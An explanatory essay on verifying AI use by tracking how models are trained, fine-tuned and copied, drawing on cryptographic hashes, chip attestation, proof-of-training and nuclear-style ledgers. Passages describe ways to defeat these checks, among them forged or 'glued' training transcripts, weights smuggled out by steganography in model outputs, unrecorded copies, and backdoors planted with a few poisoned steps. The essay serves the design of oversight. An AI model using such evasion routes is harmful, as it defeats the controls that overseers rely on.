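# Controlling how AI models are made and changed in order to track and verify their use

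## What a model, a copy and a run of a model are

One proposed way to govern AI is to control how models are made and changed. Developers would keep a record each time they created, altered or copied a powerful model, and an outside party would check those records, so that an investigator could later match a given use of AI to a known model. This is meant to make rules about use enforceable, because a ban on some use of a model achieves little if nobody knows which models exist, where their copies are or which of them produced a given output. The idea borrows from machine learning, cryptography, computer security and arms control, and much of it is still theoretical. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by researchers at the think tank RAND and elsewhere, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concede that many of the technologies they describe "have yet to be built or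 stress-tested".

### Weights, training and inference

The *Glossary* of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) defines an AI model as a component of an information system that implements AI technology. Today's large models consist of program code, usually short, that lays out a calculation, and weights, a very long list of numbers that the calculation uses. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of model weights, describes weights as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour and capture what it has learned.

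Running a trained model to get an output is called inference. In outline, a program running a language model cuts the user's text into short pieces called tokens, turns each token into a row of numbers, and passes these rows through many layers of multiplication and addition in which the weights are the multipliers. The result is a score for every token that could come next. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

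Training is the process that sets the weights, which start out as random numbers. The computer uses the weights to predict how a piece of text continues, measures how far the prediction was from the actual continuation, and works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, so a weight *w* becomes *w* − *ηg*, where *g* is the rate at which the error grows as *w* grows and *η* is a small step size. The first and largest stage, pre-training, repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the resources for building a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.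 Post-training, a shorter second stage, then adapts the model to particular tasks and standards of behaviour. Developers often keep adjusting the weights after release, so one product name may refer to a series of slightly different models.

### Copies

All that spending produces a file. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), takes up about 1 terabyte. A portable drive can hold that, and a network link of 10 gigabits per second can carry it in about 13 minutes. Copying the file creates a bit-for-bit identical one and leaves the original in place.

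A model is a particular set of weights with its code. A copy is one instance of those weights and code in one place, and a run is one use of a copy, from input to finished output. A company may keep thousands of copies loaded on its servers, each handling many runs at once.

Running a copy also takes far less hardware than training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a single copy of a frontier model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, and concludes that detecting which computers are running one is extremely difficult. Developers of open-weight models, who publish the weights for download, cannot recall the copies. Control over copies of other models depends on how well the holder guards the weights file.

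### How people alter a model

Whoever holds the file can change the numbers in it. The common methods are these:

- Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images, and so shifts the existing weights.
- Adapters are small sets of extra weights, often less than one per cent of the model's total, which an operator attaches to the unchanged original and can detach again.
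- Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same design, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number.
- Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so that the 1-terabyte model above shrinks to half a terabyte at 4 bits, usually with some loss of accuracy.
- Pruning removes weights, or whole groups of them, that contribute little to the output.

These changes all cost far less than pre-training. Sastry and colleagues note that inexpensive interventions after training can meaningfully change how a model behaves, including by making it less safe. Whoever keeps the registry of models has to decide which of these changes should count as making a new model.

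Distillation, by contrast, leaves the first model unchanged. A developer collects the outputs of a strong "teacher" model and trains a separate "student" model to imitate them. The student has its own weights, and its developer needs access only to the teacher's outputs, not to the teacher's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art ones, and warns that distillation can spread advanced capabilities even from models whose developers keep the weights private.

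A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. An operator can rewrite the standing instructions in the prompt, or connect the model to a web browser or to software that lets it plan and act over many steps. A model is distinct from the system built around it. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A filter that blocks harmful requests is usually part of the system, so removing it doesn't change the model's weights.

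### Terms for making and checking claims

Researchers who study verification call the two sides the prover and the verifier, terms that Baker and colleagues take from computer security. The prover, which may be a company or a government, tries to convince the verifier that it has complied with a rule. The verifier, which may be a government body or a third party, tries to find out whether that is true. Work that the prover reports is called declared, even if the report keeps the content secret, and all other work is undeclared.

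A verifier needs evidence for a prover's claims about a model, but a prover with valuable weights will not hand them over. Most of the tools for checking such claims without revealing the weights come from cryptography.

The simplest is the hash, a short code of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. The hash of a 1-terabyte weights file is just as short, and changing a single weight gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so files with matching hashes are the same for all practical purposes. If the hashes differ, the verifier cannot tell whether the change was trivial or large.

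A hash can also serve as a commitment, a published value that ties a party to data it has not revealed. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of its weights in January. In June, an inspector examines a file in a secure room and calculates its hash. If the two hashes match, the file is the one from January. If the data is short or guessable, the developer adds a random string before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could hash every likely candidate and see which one matches.

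A digital signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, a standard signature scheme, suppose the public key is the numbers 3 and 33, the private key is 7, and the hash of the statement is 2. The signer raises 2 to the seventh power to get 128, then divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature. Anyone can check it by raising 29 to the third power to get 24,389, then dividing by 33. The remainder is 2, which matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If a forger changes the statement, its hash changes and the check fails. With numbers this small, a forger could factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which no one has a practical way to factor.

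An attestation is a statement signed by a chip. The manufacturer puts a private key inside the chip, which uses it to sign a report on the software or model it has loaded. Attestation is usually combined with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the processor that shields code and data even from the machine's owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how the two could be used to check that the public is getting the model that evaluators tested. A TEE would hash the weights and code during testing and again in deployment, and matching hashes would show that the model is the same. Attestation depends on keeping the private key secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign false reports that appear to come from the chip.

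TEEs are already on the market under the name confidential computing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, explains the attraction: a developer brings a secret model, an evaluator brings a secret set of test questions, and both learn only the final result of code that both have reviewed. The board doubts that this secrecy would hold against every state. (How attestation works on real chips is a subject of its own.)

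Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of a sealed chip. They let a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a well-known illustration, a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look alike to him, and the prover claims that they have different colours. The verifier puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A prover who sees two colours can answer correctly every time, while a bluffing prover has an even chance in each round and a less than one in a million chance of surviving 20 rounds. After 20 correct answers, the verifier is confident that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is which colour. For AI, the statement might be that a certain output came from the model with a certain hash, and the proof would keep the model's weights secret.

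A trusted cluster, the least mathematical of these tools, is a small group of computers that the prover and verifier both trust to be secure and to work as claimed, perhaps because they built and guard it together. They can use it to examine secret material. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the tasks still to be done.

### Rules about use

Rules for AI may cover how a developer trains a model and what anyone does with it afterwards. The survey *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) treats deployment as a separate target of governance, alongside data, computing hardware and models.

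A rule on use might limit the permitted purposes of a model, for instance by excluding military ones. It might require a safety filter on inputs or outputs in every large deployment, or halt the use of a model that has turned out too dangerous. It might also limit automated AI research, in which a developer sets many copies of a model to work on designing its successor. All of that research can be inference by a model whose training broke no rule, so an inspector who looked only at training would not detect it, just as they would not detect a missing filter.

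Baker and colleagues argue that such rules differ less than they seem to, because much of the work in each case is establishing which models, data and code someone used. The verifier can then run whatever test the rule requires. For rules on inference, Scher and Thiergart name two conditions. The verifier must know of every running copy of the model, and each copy must have the required oversight. They consider both hard to meet. The first requires security strict enough to keep the weights inside known data centres, and the second may require new chips or secure add-ons to existing ones.

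Baker and colleagues give three reasons why it is not enough for a verifier to test the products that companies offer to the public. First, these tests reveal nothing about private deployments, such as a disinformation operation or unsafe research inside a company. Second, a dishonest operator might recognise the tester and give them misleading results. Third, a verifier may need to know a model's history as well as its behaviour. If a model is easy to misuse, it matters whether its safeguards were weak from the start or whether someone removed them by fine-tuning.

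### Why hardware is the usual point of control

Most proposals begin with the chips. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons, which later work has largely adopted. Large computing clusters are detectable because they use so much power. One with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling. Hardware is excludable, since whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, and two parties cannot use the same computing power at the same time. It can be quantified, by number of chips or by operations per second. Finally, very few firms make it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that make new cutting-edge AI chips.

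A trained model is harder to find and measure than computing hardware. Sastry and colleagues rate hardware high on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration of supply. They rate trained models low on detectability and quantifiability, medium on excludability, and high only on concentration of supply. Algorithms are no easier to restrict once they are public, and they give the example of RSA, the scheme behind the toy signature above, which the US government tried and failed to restrict access to in the 1970s.

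The case for hardware is strongest for large-scale computing. It is much weaker for small deployments, especially when the weights are easy to obtain, because operators can compress a model to run on far less powerful equipment than its training required. A state might also hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a company can rent chips in a country with looser rules. Even a complete map of the world's data centres would not identify the models inside them. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the models would require owners to monitor and report how their computers are used, which raises privacy concerns, and to separate AI work from the other work most data centres run.

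## Why control over making models would make their use traceable

Controlling how models are made is another way to identify the models inside a data centre. The verifier would follow each model from its creation onwards and so could recognise it wherever it later ran. The argument has four premises:

1. Every relevant model begins in a process that the developer records and the verifier can check.
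2. The records include every later alteration.
3. Anyone who copies a model either has permission or gets caught.
4. The verifier can match each run to a model in the records.

If all four are true, every run of a relevant model comes from a known copy of a known model, and a government can decide which rules apply to it. But all four have to be true without exception, which is difficult to establish because a verifier can easily be given records of models but cannot easily be shown that the records are complete. Harack, Trager and colleagues describe the same problem with information given to verifiers in their discussion of monitoring staff in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from the University of Oxford.

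### Origins and alterations

Small models, such as a student's spam filter, don't need to be recorded, so "relevant" implies a threshold, usually an amount of computing. That threshold would have to keep falling, because a fixed one would miss increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

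A record of origin also has to be more than a hash, which identifies a file but doesn't show where it came from. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* introduced "Proof-of-Training-Data", any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced a set of weights. Such a procedure could also confirm how much computing the training used.

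If the record of origins is incomplete, someone can hold a model that isn't in the registry. A verifier might still notice it running on monitored chips, because the run would match no known model, but would miss it on chips the verifier doesn't know about. The records also have to start before developers train dangerous systems. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) notes that once such systems exist, controls on training lose much of their relevance and governments have to turn to controls on inference.

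Changes to a model are harder to record than its creation because they take so little computing power. Barnett and Scher point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that if fine-tuning alone could make a model dangerous, the threshold for a dangerous amount of computing would be low. A verifier would then have to watch small computing clusters as well as the largest ones.

Suppose a model passes its safety tests, and someone then removes its safeguards by fine-tuning it without telling the registry. The altered file has a new hash, so a verifier who requires an exact match learns only that an unknown model has run. A verifier who accepts a close match may mistake the altered model for the original and assume it still has its safeguards.

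The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* presents a proof of concept for a record that would help here. This "Secure AI Bill of Materials" uses hardware security features to show where a model came from and whether anyone has tampered with it. It is still far from a system that covers every developer.

### Copies and runs

If people can copy models unnoticed, the verifier may not know who is running them or where, even if the registry describes every model correctly. The premise that models cannot be copied unnoticed is the one most exposed to theft. Barnett and Scher judged in May 2025 that AI projects fell far short of the security needed to keep out states.

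If the verifier cannot match runs to models, the registry only lists the models that exist, and the verifier cannot tell which of them did a particular piece of work. The difficulty of matching depends on where the investigation starts. An inspector in a data centre may have access to the chips, the input and the output. Someone who finds a piece of propaganda online has only the text, and would have to search every operator's logs for it. If the propagandist had rewritten a few sentences by hand, a search for the exact text would fail. Control over models therefore helps inspectors at known sites much more than investigators who start from an anonymous document.

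Controlling copies and checking runs also depend on each other. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has taken control of a server and smuggles the weights out by hiding them in the model's ordinary responses, a form of steganography. The paper proposes verifying the inference as a defence. If a verifier can confirm that the recorded model would have produced the responses, the attacker has much less room to hide anything in them.

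### Two conditions for monitoring a model's use

Scher and Thiergart set two conditions for verifying how a model is used. The verifier must know of every running copy, and each copy must have the required oversight. These conditions apply to any property of the model's use, such as whether people are using it to make weapons.

They discuss several ways to know of all the copies:

- **Containing the weights.** The weights stay in the data centre where the developer trained the model, or in a small number of others, and the verifier monitors those sites closely. The security has to hold against insiders, including the government of the country that hosts the data centre. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to five years to develop.
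- **Encrypting the weights.** Only certain chips can decrypt the model, so it can run only on those chips. The weakness is that the chips themselves may not be secure enough.
- **Centralising one part of the calculation.** Anyone may run most of the model anywhere, but one layer runs only in a monitored data centre, which therefore takes part in every run. Scher and Thiergart call this speculative. It works only if outsiders find the missing layer very difficult to reproduce.
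- **Restricting nearly all AI chips.** Chips around the world refuse to run unapproved models, or report when they do. The estimate here is two to six years. If the model needs more than about 64 cutting-edge chips, this may be feasible but very difficult. If it runs on consumer hardware, it probably isn't feasible at all.

Scher and Thiergart consider containment in a few monitored locations the most promising approach. Their reasoning is persuasive, because containment requires close control of a few buildings, while restricting chips requires control of almost every relevant chip in the world. But Harack and colleagues wrote that no civilian AI data center was then believed to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities, and that reaching that level of security would take years of sustained work. Scher and Thiergart want that work to start early, because strong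 security for the weights may be the only chance to monitor inference.

One way to oversee the known copies could be a filter that checks each input and output. The verifier then has to know that the filter is really running. One option is to rerun the filter on a sample of past requests in a trusted cluster and check whether the results match those the operator reported.

The two conditions apply to one model at a time. A verifier could know of every copy of one model and still miss another that someone trained in secret, or a fine-tuned version that nobody reported. To apply the conditions to all relevant models, the verifier also needs the records of how models were made and changed.

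### Four claims to verify

Baker and colleagues start from the computing hardware. In their framework of July 2025, organisations declare the large clusters of AI chips they own and the work they do on them, using technology that keeps the details confidential. The verifier then has to confirm four claims:

- The declarations are accurate, so the declared models and outputs really came about in the way the prover reports.
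- The declared work has the required properties. For example, a model has passed a test, or its training data contains no prohibited biological sequences.
- The known clusters are doing no large-scale work that the prover has left out.
- There are no large hidden clusters, including scattered collections of chips under one party's control.

If all four are true, no large-scale use of AI breaks the rules. Baker and colleagues warn that the system is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a prover who wants to cheat will do so where detection is least likely. Suppose a verifier has a 90 per cent chance of catching a false declaration, a prohibited property or undeclared work in a known cluster, but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster. A prover who wants to cheat would then build a hidden cluster, so the overall chance of detection is about 30 per cent. A prover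 might also combine several small violations into a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin in the thresholds.

Most of the argument for controlling models fits this framework well. Checks on accuracy support the records of origins and alterations, and also let the verifier match declared runs to declared models. The searches for undeclared work and hidden clusters guard against a prover who leaves a training run or a deployment out of the records. Once the verifier knows which model did what, the check on required properties establishes whether the rules allowed it.

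Copying a model, however, takes almost no computing, so it would not show up in an account of how the chips spent their time. Baker and colleagues' proposal would detect an illicit copy only when someone ran it on a large scale, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They acknowledge that a frontier model may be dangerous even on a smaller scale.

They think only two of the types of verification they examine might cover small deployments: security features inside the chips, and devices that intercept the data passing between chips. These might show that a model has stayed contained and that all its uses are known. Power meters are too imprecise to pick out a small deployment, and whistleblowers and interviews are unlikely to be reliable when only a few people need to know about it. A government that wants to trace small-scale use therefore has to control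 copies of the model as well as account for computing.

Some rules require less than this. Baker and colleagues say that if a company must serve customers the model it advertises rather than a cheaper one, the verifier only has to check that the declarations are accurate. To verify a limit on how many chips a party may own, the verifier has to look for hidden clusters but can ignore how the chips are used. A ban on a particular use is much more demanding, since the verifier has to show that nobody is violating it anywhere.

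### A ledger for one model

A small example shows what records of copies can and cannot reveal. A developer registers a model, M, with four copies, M1 to M4, two in data centre A and two in data centre B. Over the next three months, staff copy M1 to data centre B as M5 and delete M3. They also fine-tune M4 and save the result over the original file, which leaves a derived model, N, with a single copy, N1.

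| Entry | Data centre A | Data centre B | Copies of M | Copies of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | M1, M2 | M3, M4 | 4 | 0 |
| Copy M1 to B as M5 | M1, M2 | M3, M4, M5 | 5 | 0 |
| Delete M3 | M1, M2 | M4, M5 | 4 | 0 |
| Fine-tune M4 into N1 | M1, M2 | M5, N1 | 3 | 1 |
| Closing inventory | M1, M2 | M5, N1 | 3 | 1 |

For M, the sum is 4 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 3. An inspector who hashes every model file in both data centres should find three files with M's hash and one with N's. The entry for N1 lists M as its parent, so if N1 later causes harm, an investigator can trace it back to M4 and the staff who altered it.

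Suppose an engineer makes a secret copy of M2. If the copy is stored unaltered on a server in data centre A, the inspector finds four files with M's hash instead of the expected three. If the engineer has encrypted the copy, its hash is different and its contents look like random data. The inspector may notice a very large, unexplained file, but can't tell that it is M.

If the engineer has carried the copy out on a portable drive, the inspector notices nothing, because M2 is still in its place, the files match the closing inventory and the ledger balances. The inspector would also miss a copy of M3 that the staff made at another site before they deleted the original. An inspector can watch them wipe a disk, but cannot tell from the empty disk whether they copied its contents earlier.

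An inspector can therefore use the ledger to identify a surplus copy at a site they search, but not a copy anywhere else. To deal with copies elsewhere, the verifier has to stop the weights from leaving the known sites or detect a copy when someone runs it.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear inspectors have long used ledgers like this one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether a state's declarations are correct (what they contain is true) and complete (they leave nothing out). Baker and colleagues built their framework on this distinction.

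To account for nuclear material, inspectors take the amount a plant held at the start of a period, add what came in and subtract what went out. They then compare the result with what they measure at the plant. If a plant began with 100 kilograms of plutonium, received 20 and shipped 30, it should have 90. If the inspectors find only 82, 8 kilograms are missing, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one nuclear weapon. When findings are ambiguous, the agency often has the plant's whole physical inventory taken again, which is slow and expensive.

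This works for plutonium because a theft of 8 kilograms leaves the stock 8 kilograms short. Copying a model leaves the original intact, so even a perfect recount at the known sites would find nothing missing. The thief can also turn one stolen weights file into a thousand within a week, whereas the amount of stolen plutonium stays the same.

Models are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because comparing hashes shows whether two files are identical, while nuclear measurements always have some error. At a large plant, that error can be big enough for several kilograms of plutonium to go missing unnoticed. But hashes help only with the files an inspector can examine.

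The comparison works much better for chips. Chips, like fuel rods, are physical objects that inspectors can count, and inspectors can notice if any are missing. Their working time is also limited. A thousand chips provide 24,000 chip-hours a day, and any hours spent on a secret run are unavailable for declared work. Baker and colleagues add that AI chips are relatively specialised, so a verifier can account for them without watching much unrelated activity. Harack and colleagues argue that well-established methods from nuclear arms control, such as inspecting buildings and monitoring their entrances, could show which hardware a data centre contains.

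### Classifying all computation instead

A government might try to monitor computing itself for prohibited activity instead of keeping track of models.

To control models, a verifier has to observe training, alteration and copying, and identify which model each run uses, but often doesn't need to read users' prompts or the model's answers. Classifying computation instead requires the verifier to observe every chip that could do prohibited work and learn enough about each task to judge whether it is prohibited. The number of chips could be very large. Scher and Thiergart note that a personal laptop can already run small models, so governments might have to monitor laptops if small models became dangerous.

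The least intrusive methods rely on outside signals such as power consumption. Scher and Thiergart doubt that these would work well against a state trying to disguise its activities, although temporary access to the code might help by giving the verifier correctly labelled examples. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. For instance, a group of 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger volume of data the group would have to exchange to take part in a large training run elsewhere.

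Even if this worked perfectly, it would only separate training from inference. Baker and colleagues consider that distinction too coarse for most of the rules they discuss, particularly because developers may increasingly use inference to generate training data. The distinction would also help little with rules on use, since a translation service and a disinformation campaign both use inference.

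A verifier who wants to know the purpose of a task therefore has to look at its content, probably with an automated filter. Control over models cannot replace this, because a fully registered model can help one user write a grant application and another write a fraudulent email, and the registry entry is the same in both cases. But inspecting content may not be enough either. If nobody is allowed to run a certain model at all, even a harmless conversation with it is a violation, and the text may not reveal that. Harack and colleagues add that even someone who could inspect all the data entering and leaving a data centre would not know its full meaning.

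In practice, a filter requires an inventory of copies, because it can only check the copies someone has attached it to. The inventory in turn requires some monitoring of chips, because otherwise someone could run an unrecorded model alongside the recorded ones.

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated how close the necessary tools were to being usable. They gave data-centre monitoring and restrictions their highest rating, meaning that no technological hurdles remained. However, this category included both blunt measures, such as switches that turn the chips off, and the classification from outside signals that Scher and Thiergart had found difficult. Security for model weights still needed significant work. Monitoring through special hardware or software and models that run only on specific hardware got the lowest rating, meaning that they lacked even working prototypes.

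## Proving how a model was trained and altered

To support a registry entry on a model's origin, the developer has to show that the declared data, code and amount of computing produced the declared weights. Retraining the model and comparing the weights would test this, but for a leading model it would mean paying for the whole run twice. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to catch false claims by repeating only parts of a run. Some have built working prototypes, though the ones described here handle models of at most 14 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

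### Shavit's 2023 proposal

One early method of this kind is proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. Whoever trained a model can keep its intermediate weights, which a thief who copied only the finished file doesn't have, and a verifier can repeat the training between some of them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model, Shavit adapted this method to the verification of rules on large training runs. In Shavit's design, a check would go roughly like this:

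1. Before training, the developer commits to the settings and to the data in order, and the chips log a hash of both. The starting weights come from a known random-number generator and a short seed, so that the verifier can later confirm they were random.
2. During training, each chip holds a slice of the model's weights. At random moments the chip's firmware pauses it, copies the slice and logs a hash that the developer cannot change. If the moments were predictable, the developer could load fake weights just in time.
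3. The developer keeps a training transcript. It consists of the code and settings, the data in the order of use, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals, known as checkpoints.
4. The developer reports hashes of the transcript. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, read the logs and look for signs of tampering.
5. The verifier picks segments of the run, each between two neighbouring checkpoints. The developer loads the real data and weights into a trusted cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the training in those segments and compares the results.
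6. The cluster outputs only a pass or a fail, so the verifier never sees the data or the weights.

To check a segment, the cluster starts from a checkpoint *W*ᵢ and trains for *k* steps on the listed data, which gives new weights *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ. The segment passes if ‖*W*ᵢ₊ₖ − *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < *ε*, meaning that the distance between the recorded and retrained weights is below a small tolerance.

The logged slices tie the transcript to the chips, because the run it describes must include the exact weights that a chip held at a moment nobody could predict. Without the slices, a developer could train a prohibited model and hand over a consistent transcript of some other, harmless run. The early commitment also helps, because a developer who commits before training doesn't yet know which weights the chips will log.

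Inspectors could check a sample of chips rather than every one. In Shavit's example, an owner with 100,000 H100 chips uses some of them for a prohibited run of about 10²⁵ operations. If each chip logs a slice every ten days on average, about 770 inspections a year give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one incriminating chip within a month of the run's end. Smaller runs take many more inspections, about 24,000 a year for one the size of GPT-3.

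Shavit presented this as a high-level design with open problems. The hardest is that a developer is better placed to forge a training transcript than the thief Jia and colleagues had in mind. The developer has the true transcript and may be willing to use more computing power on a fake than on the original training. Other researchers had already found ways to defeat proof-of-learning without these advantages.

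### Choosing the segments

The verifier should reveal the chosen segments only after the developer has committed to the transcript. A developer who knew the choice in advance could train those segments honestly and cheat in the rest.

Checking training steps at random is much more likely to catch a developer who cheats often than one who cheats once. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) calculate the odds for a fine-tuning run of 200 steps, of which an auditor checks ten. The auditor has a 41 per cent chance of picking at least one falsified step if the provider falsified ten, but only a 5 per cent chance if the provider falsified one. This is a serious weakness because a few poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

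The verifier can try to improve the odds of finding altered steps by checking those that look unusual. Jia and colleagues gave priority to the steps with the largest changes in the weights. Xia and colleagues rank steps by how sharply the reported training error changed and how far the weights moved, then send most of the checks to the top 15 per cent. They tested this on a model with 7 billion weights. When five of 200 steps used four times the agreed learning rate (the step size in training), 19 checks gave a 90 per cent chance of hitting one of the five, compared with 74 checks at random. When the provider had skipped five updates instead, the ranking mostly missed them, and in two of three runs it took 92 checks. These figures also depend on the researchers knowing which steps they had altered, which a real auditor would not know. The ranking also relies on reports written by the provider.

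Random checks are unlikely to catch some forged training records. Baker and colleagues describe "glue-ing", in which a developer joins records of different training runs and presents them as one. Every segment is genuine except the one at the join, so a verifier who reruns ten of 1,000 segments at random has a 1 per cent chance of catching the forgery. They recommend adding tests that take little computation and cover every segment, such as a search for sudden jumps in the size of the weight changes.

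### How closely the results must match

Even an honest rerun of training rarely gives exactly the same weights, because computers round their results and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds 100.4 to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that even the same hardware can give different results if it schedules the work differently.

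Over many training steps, these differences grow. The tolerance *ε* allows for them, but it also leaves room for cheating. Xia and colleagues warn that a provider could make changes that are each small enough to pass a check but that add up. How much this matters depends on the size of the noise. Baker and colleagues note that in some of Choi and colleagues' training experiments, hardware noise was small compared with the signs of cheating.

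The alternative is to remove the noise. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that their company, Gensyn, trained so that anyone can repeat any step and get exactly the same bits. Their software fixes the order of every sum, the rounding rules, the random numbers and the order of the data, so the results are identical on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. The model has 1.6 billion weights and trained on 400 billion tokens over about four weeks. Gensyn published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. An auditor can repeat one of the 80,957 steps on a home computer, but no home computer could repeat them all, so the company wants many volunteers to share the work.

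Reproducible training is much slower than normal training. On the same 48 chips, standard software processed 1,136,000 tokens per second and the reproducible version 217,500, so Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducible training takes about five times as long. That comparison leaves out the hashing of the weights at every step, which the actual run included. Hashing lowers the speed to 169,400 tokens per second, nearly seven times slower than the standard software. The company expects to remove most of the slowdown from hashing, but a developer who spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run is unlikely to accept even the fivefold slowdown. For large runs, verifiers will probably have to accept a tolerance until exact methods become much faster.

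### Forged data and code

A perfect match shows that the declared code turns the declared data into the declared weights, but not that the code and data are an honest account of the training.

Baker and colleagues explain how a developer who has secretly trained a prohibited model might submit "training" code that performs no training. The code copies the finished weights from the data files, where the developer has hidden them, so a verifier who repeats any segment gets the expected weights. A subtler forger would leave the code alone and construct artificial data or special starting weights so that ordinary training produces the desired result.

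Choi and colleagues developed two defences against forged data. The first makes the developer commit to a random seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. This defeats any forgery that needs the examples in a particular order. The second relies on a model performing better, for a short time, on examples it has just been trained on. The verifier tests a checkpoint on the data that the transcript lists immediately before it. If the model does no better on that data than on other text, it probably wasn't trained on it. In their experiments, the checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack on proof-of-learning.

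Baker and colleagues build on this with a method they call partial re-execution with constraints. The verifier repeats random segments and also requires the whole transcript to look like real training. For example, performance should improve between checkpoints at about the rate expected from past models, and the intermediate results should be reproducible as well as the final weights. If the verifier can also account for the developer's chips, the developer has less computing power left to forge a transcript.

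Their main defence against forged code is to restrict its form. Each update has to follow the pattern

*W*ᵢ₊₁ = *W*ᵢ + *u*(*g*₁, …, *g*ᵢ)

where *g*ᵢ is the gradient (how the error changes as each weight changes) for one batch of data, and *u* is a simple rule for turning the gradients so far into a change in the weights. They suggest that *u* might have to fit into 10,000 characters of program code. The verifier then calculates the gradients with its own software. Code that copies finished weights into place cannot do so openly within this pattern. A forger could still hide something in the part of the code that runs the model and measures its error, so the verifier would concentrate on that part, perhaps with the help of an AI model trained to read code.

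Training data is harder to restrict because developers legitimately use so many kinds. A verifier could compare the data's word frequencies with those of ordinary text, or trace a sample of it to public datasets. But developers also train on text generated by other models, and a forger could rig the program that generates it.

Forgery is the main unsolved problem in checking training. Noise and cost are engineering problems, and the prototypes show some ways to reduce them, but the defences against forgery are heuristics. They stop the attacks researchers have thought of, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks may get through and that experimental tests have been limited.

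### Checking a fine-tuning run

The same method works for alterations, except that the run begins with a registered model instead of random weights. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) contains a version of this method, in which the developer signs a tree of hashes and the verifier uses the tree to check that one network came from another by a stated procedure.

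In the ledger example of the previous section, staff fine-tuned model M and obtained model N. To make that claim checkable, they would publish four values:

- the parent hash, which identifies the weights of M;
- a commitment to the dataset;
- a hash of the recipe, meaning the code, the settings and the random seed;
- the child hash, which identifies the weights of N.

The dataset commitment is usually the root of a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each example, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. Changing any example changes the root. The developer can also prove that a particular example was in a dataset of 1,024 by revealing it and ten hashes from the tree.

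To check the claim, a trusted cluster confirms that the files match the published values, runs the recipe on M and hashes the result. If the hash matches N's, the declared data and recipe turn M into N. If the hardware can't reproduce the training run exactly, the hashes will differ, and the cluster has to load N and measure the distance between its weights and those the cluster produced.

Fine-tuning is often so short that such a check can cover the entire run. One of the runs by Xia and colleagues, 100 steps on a model with 7 billion weights, took about six minutes on a single chip, and repeating it would take about as long. They did repeat a whole run of 300 steps on a model with 14 billion weights, less than half an hour of work at their measured speed, and every step matched exactly. A full repeat also catches a single falsified step that random sampling could miss. It seems the natural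 choice for the short runs that are hardest to notice in other ways.

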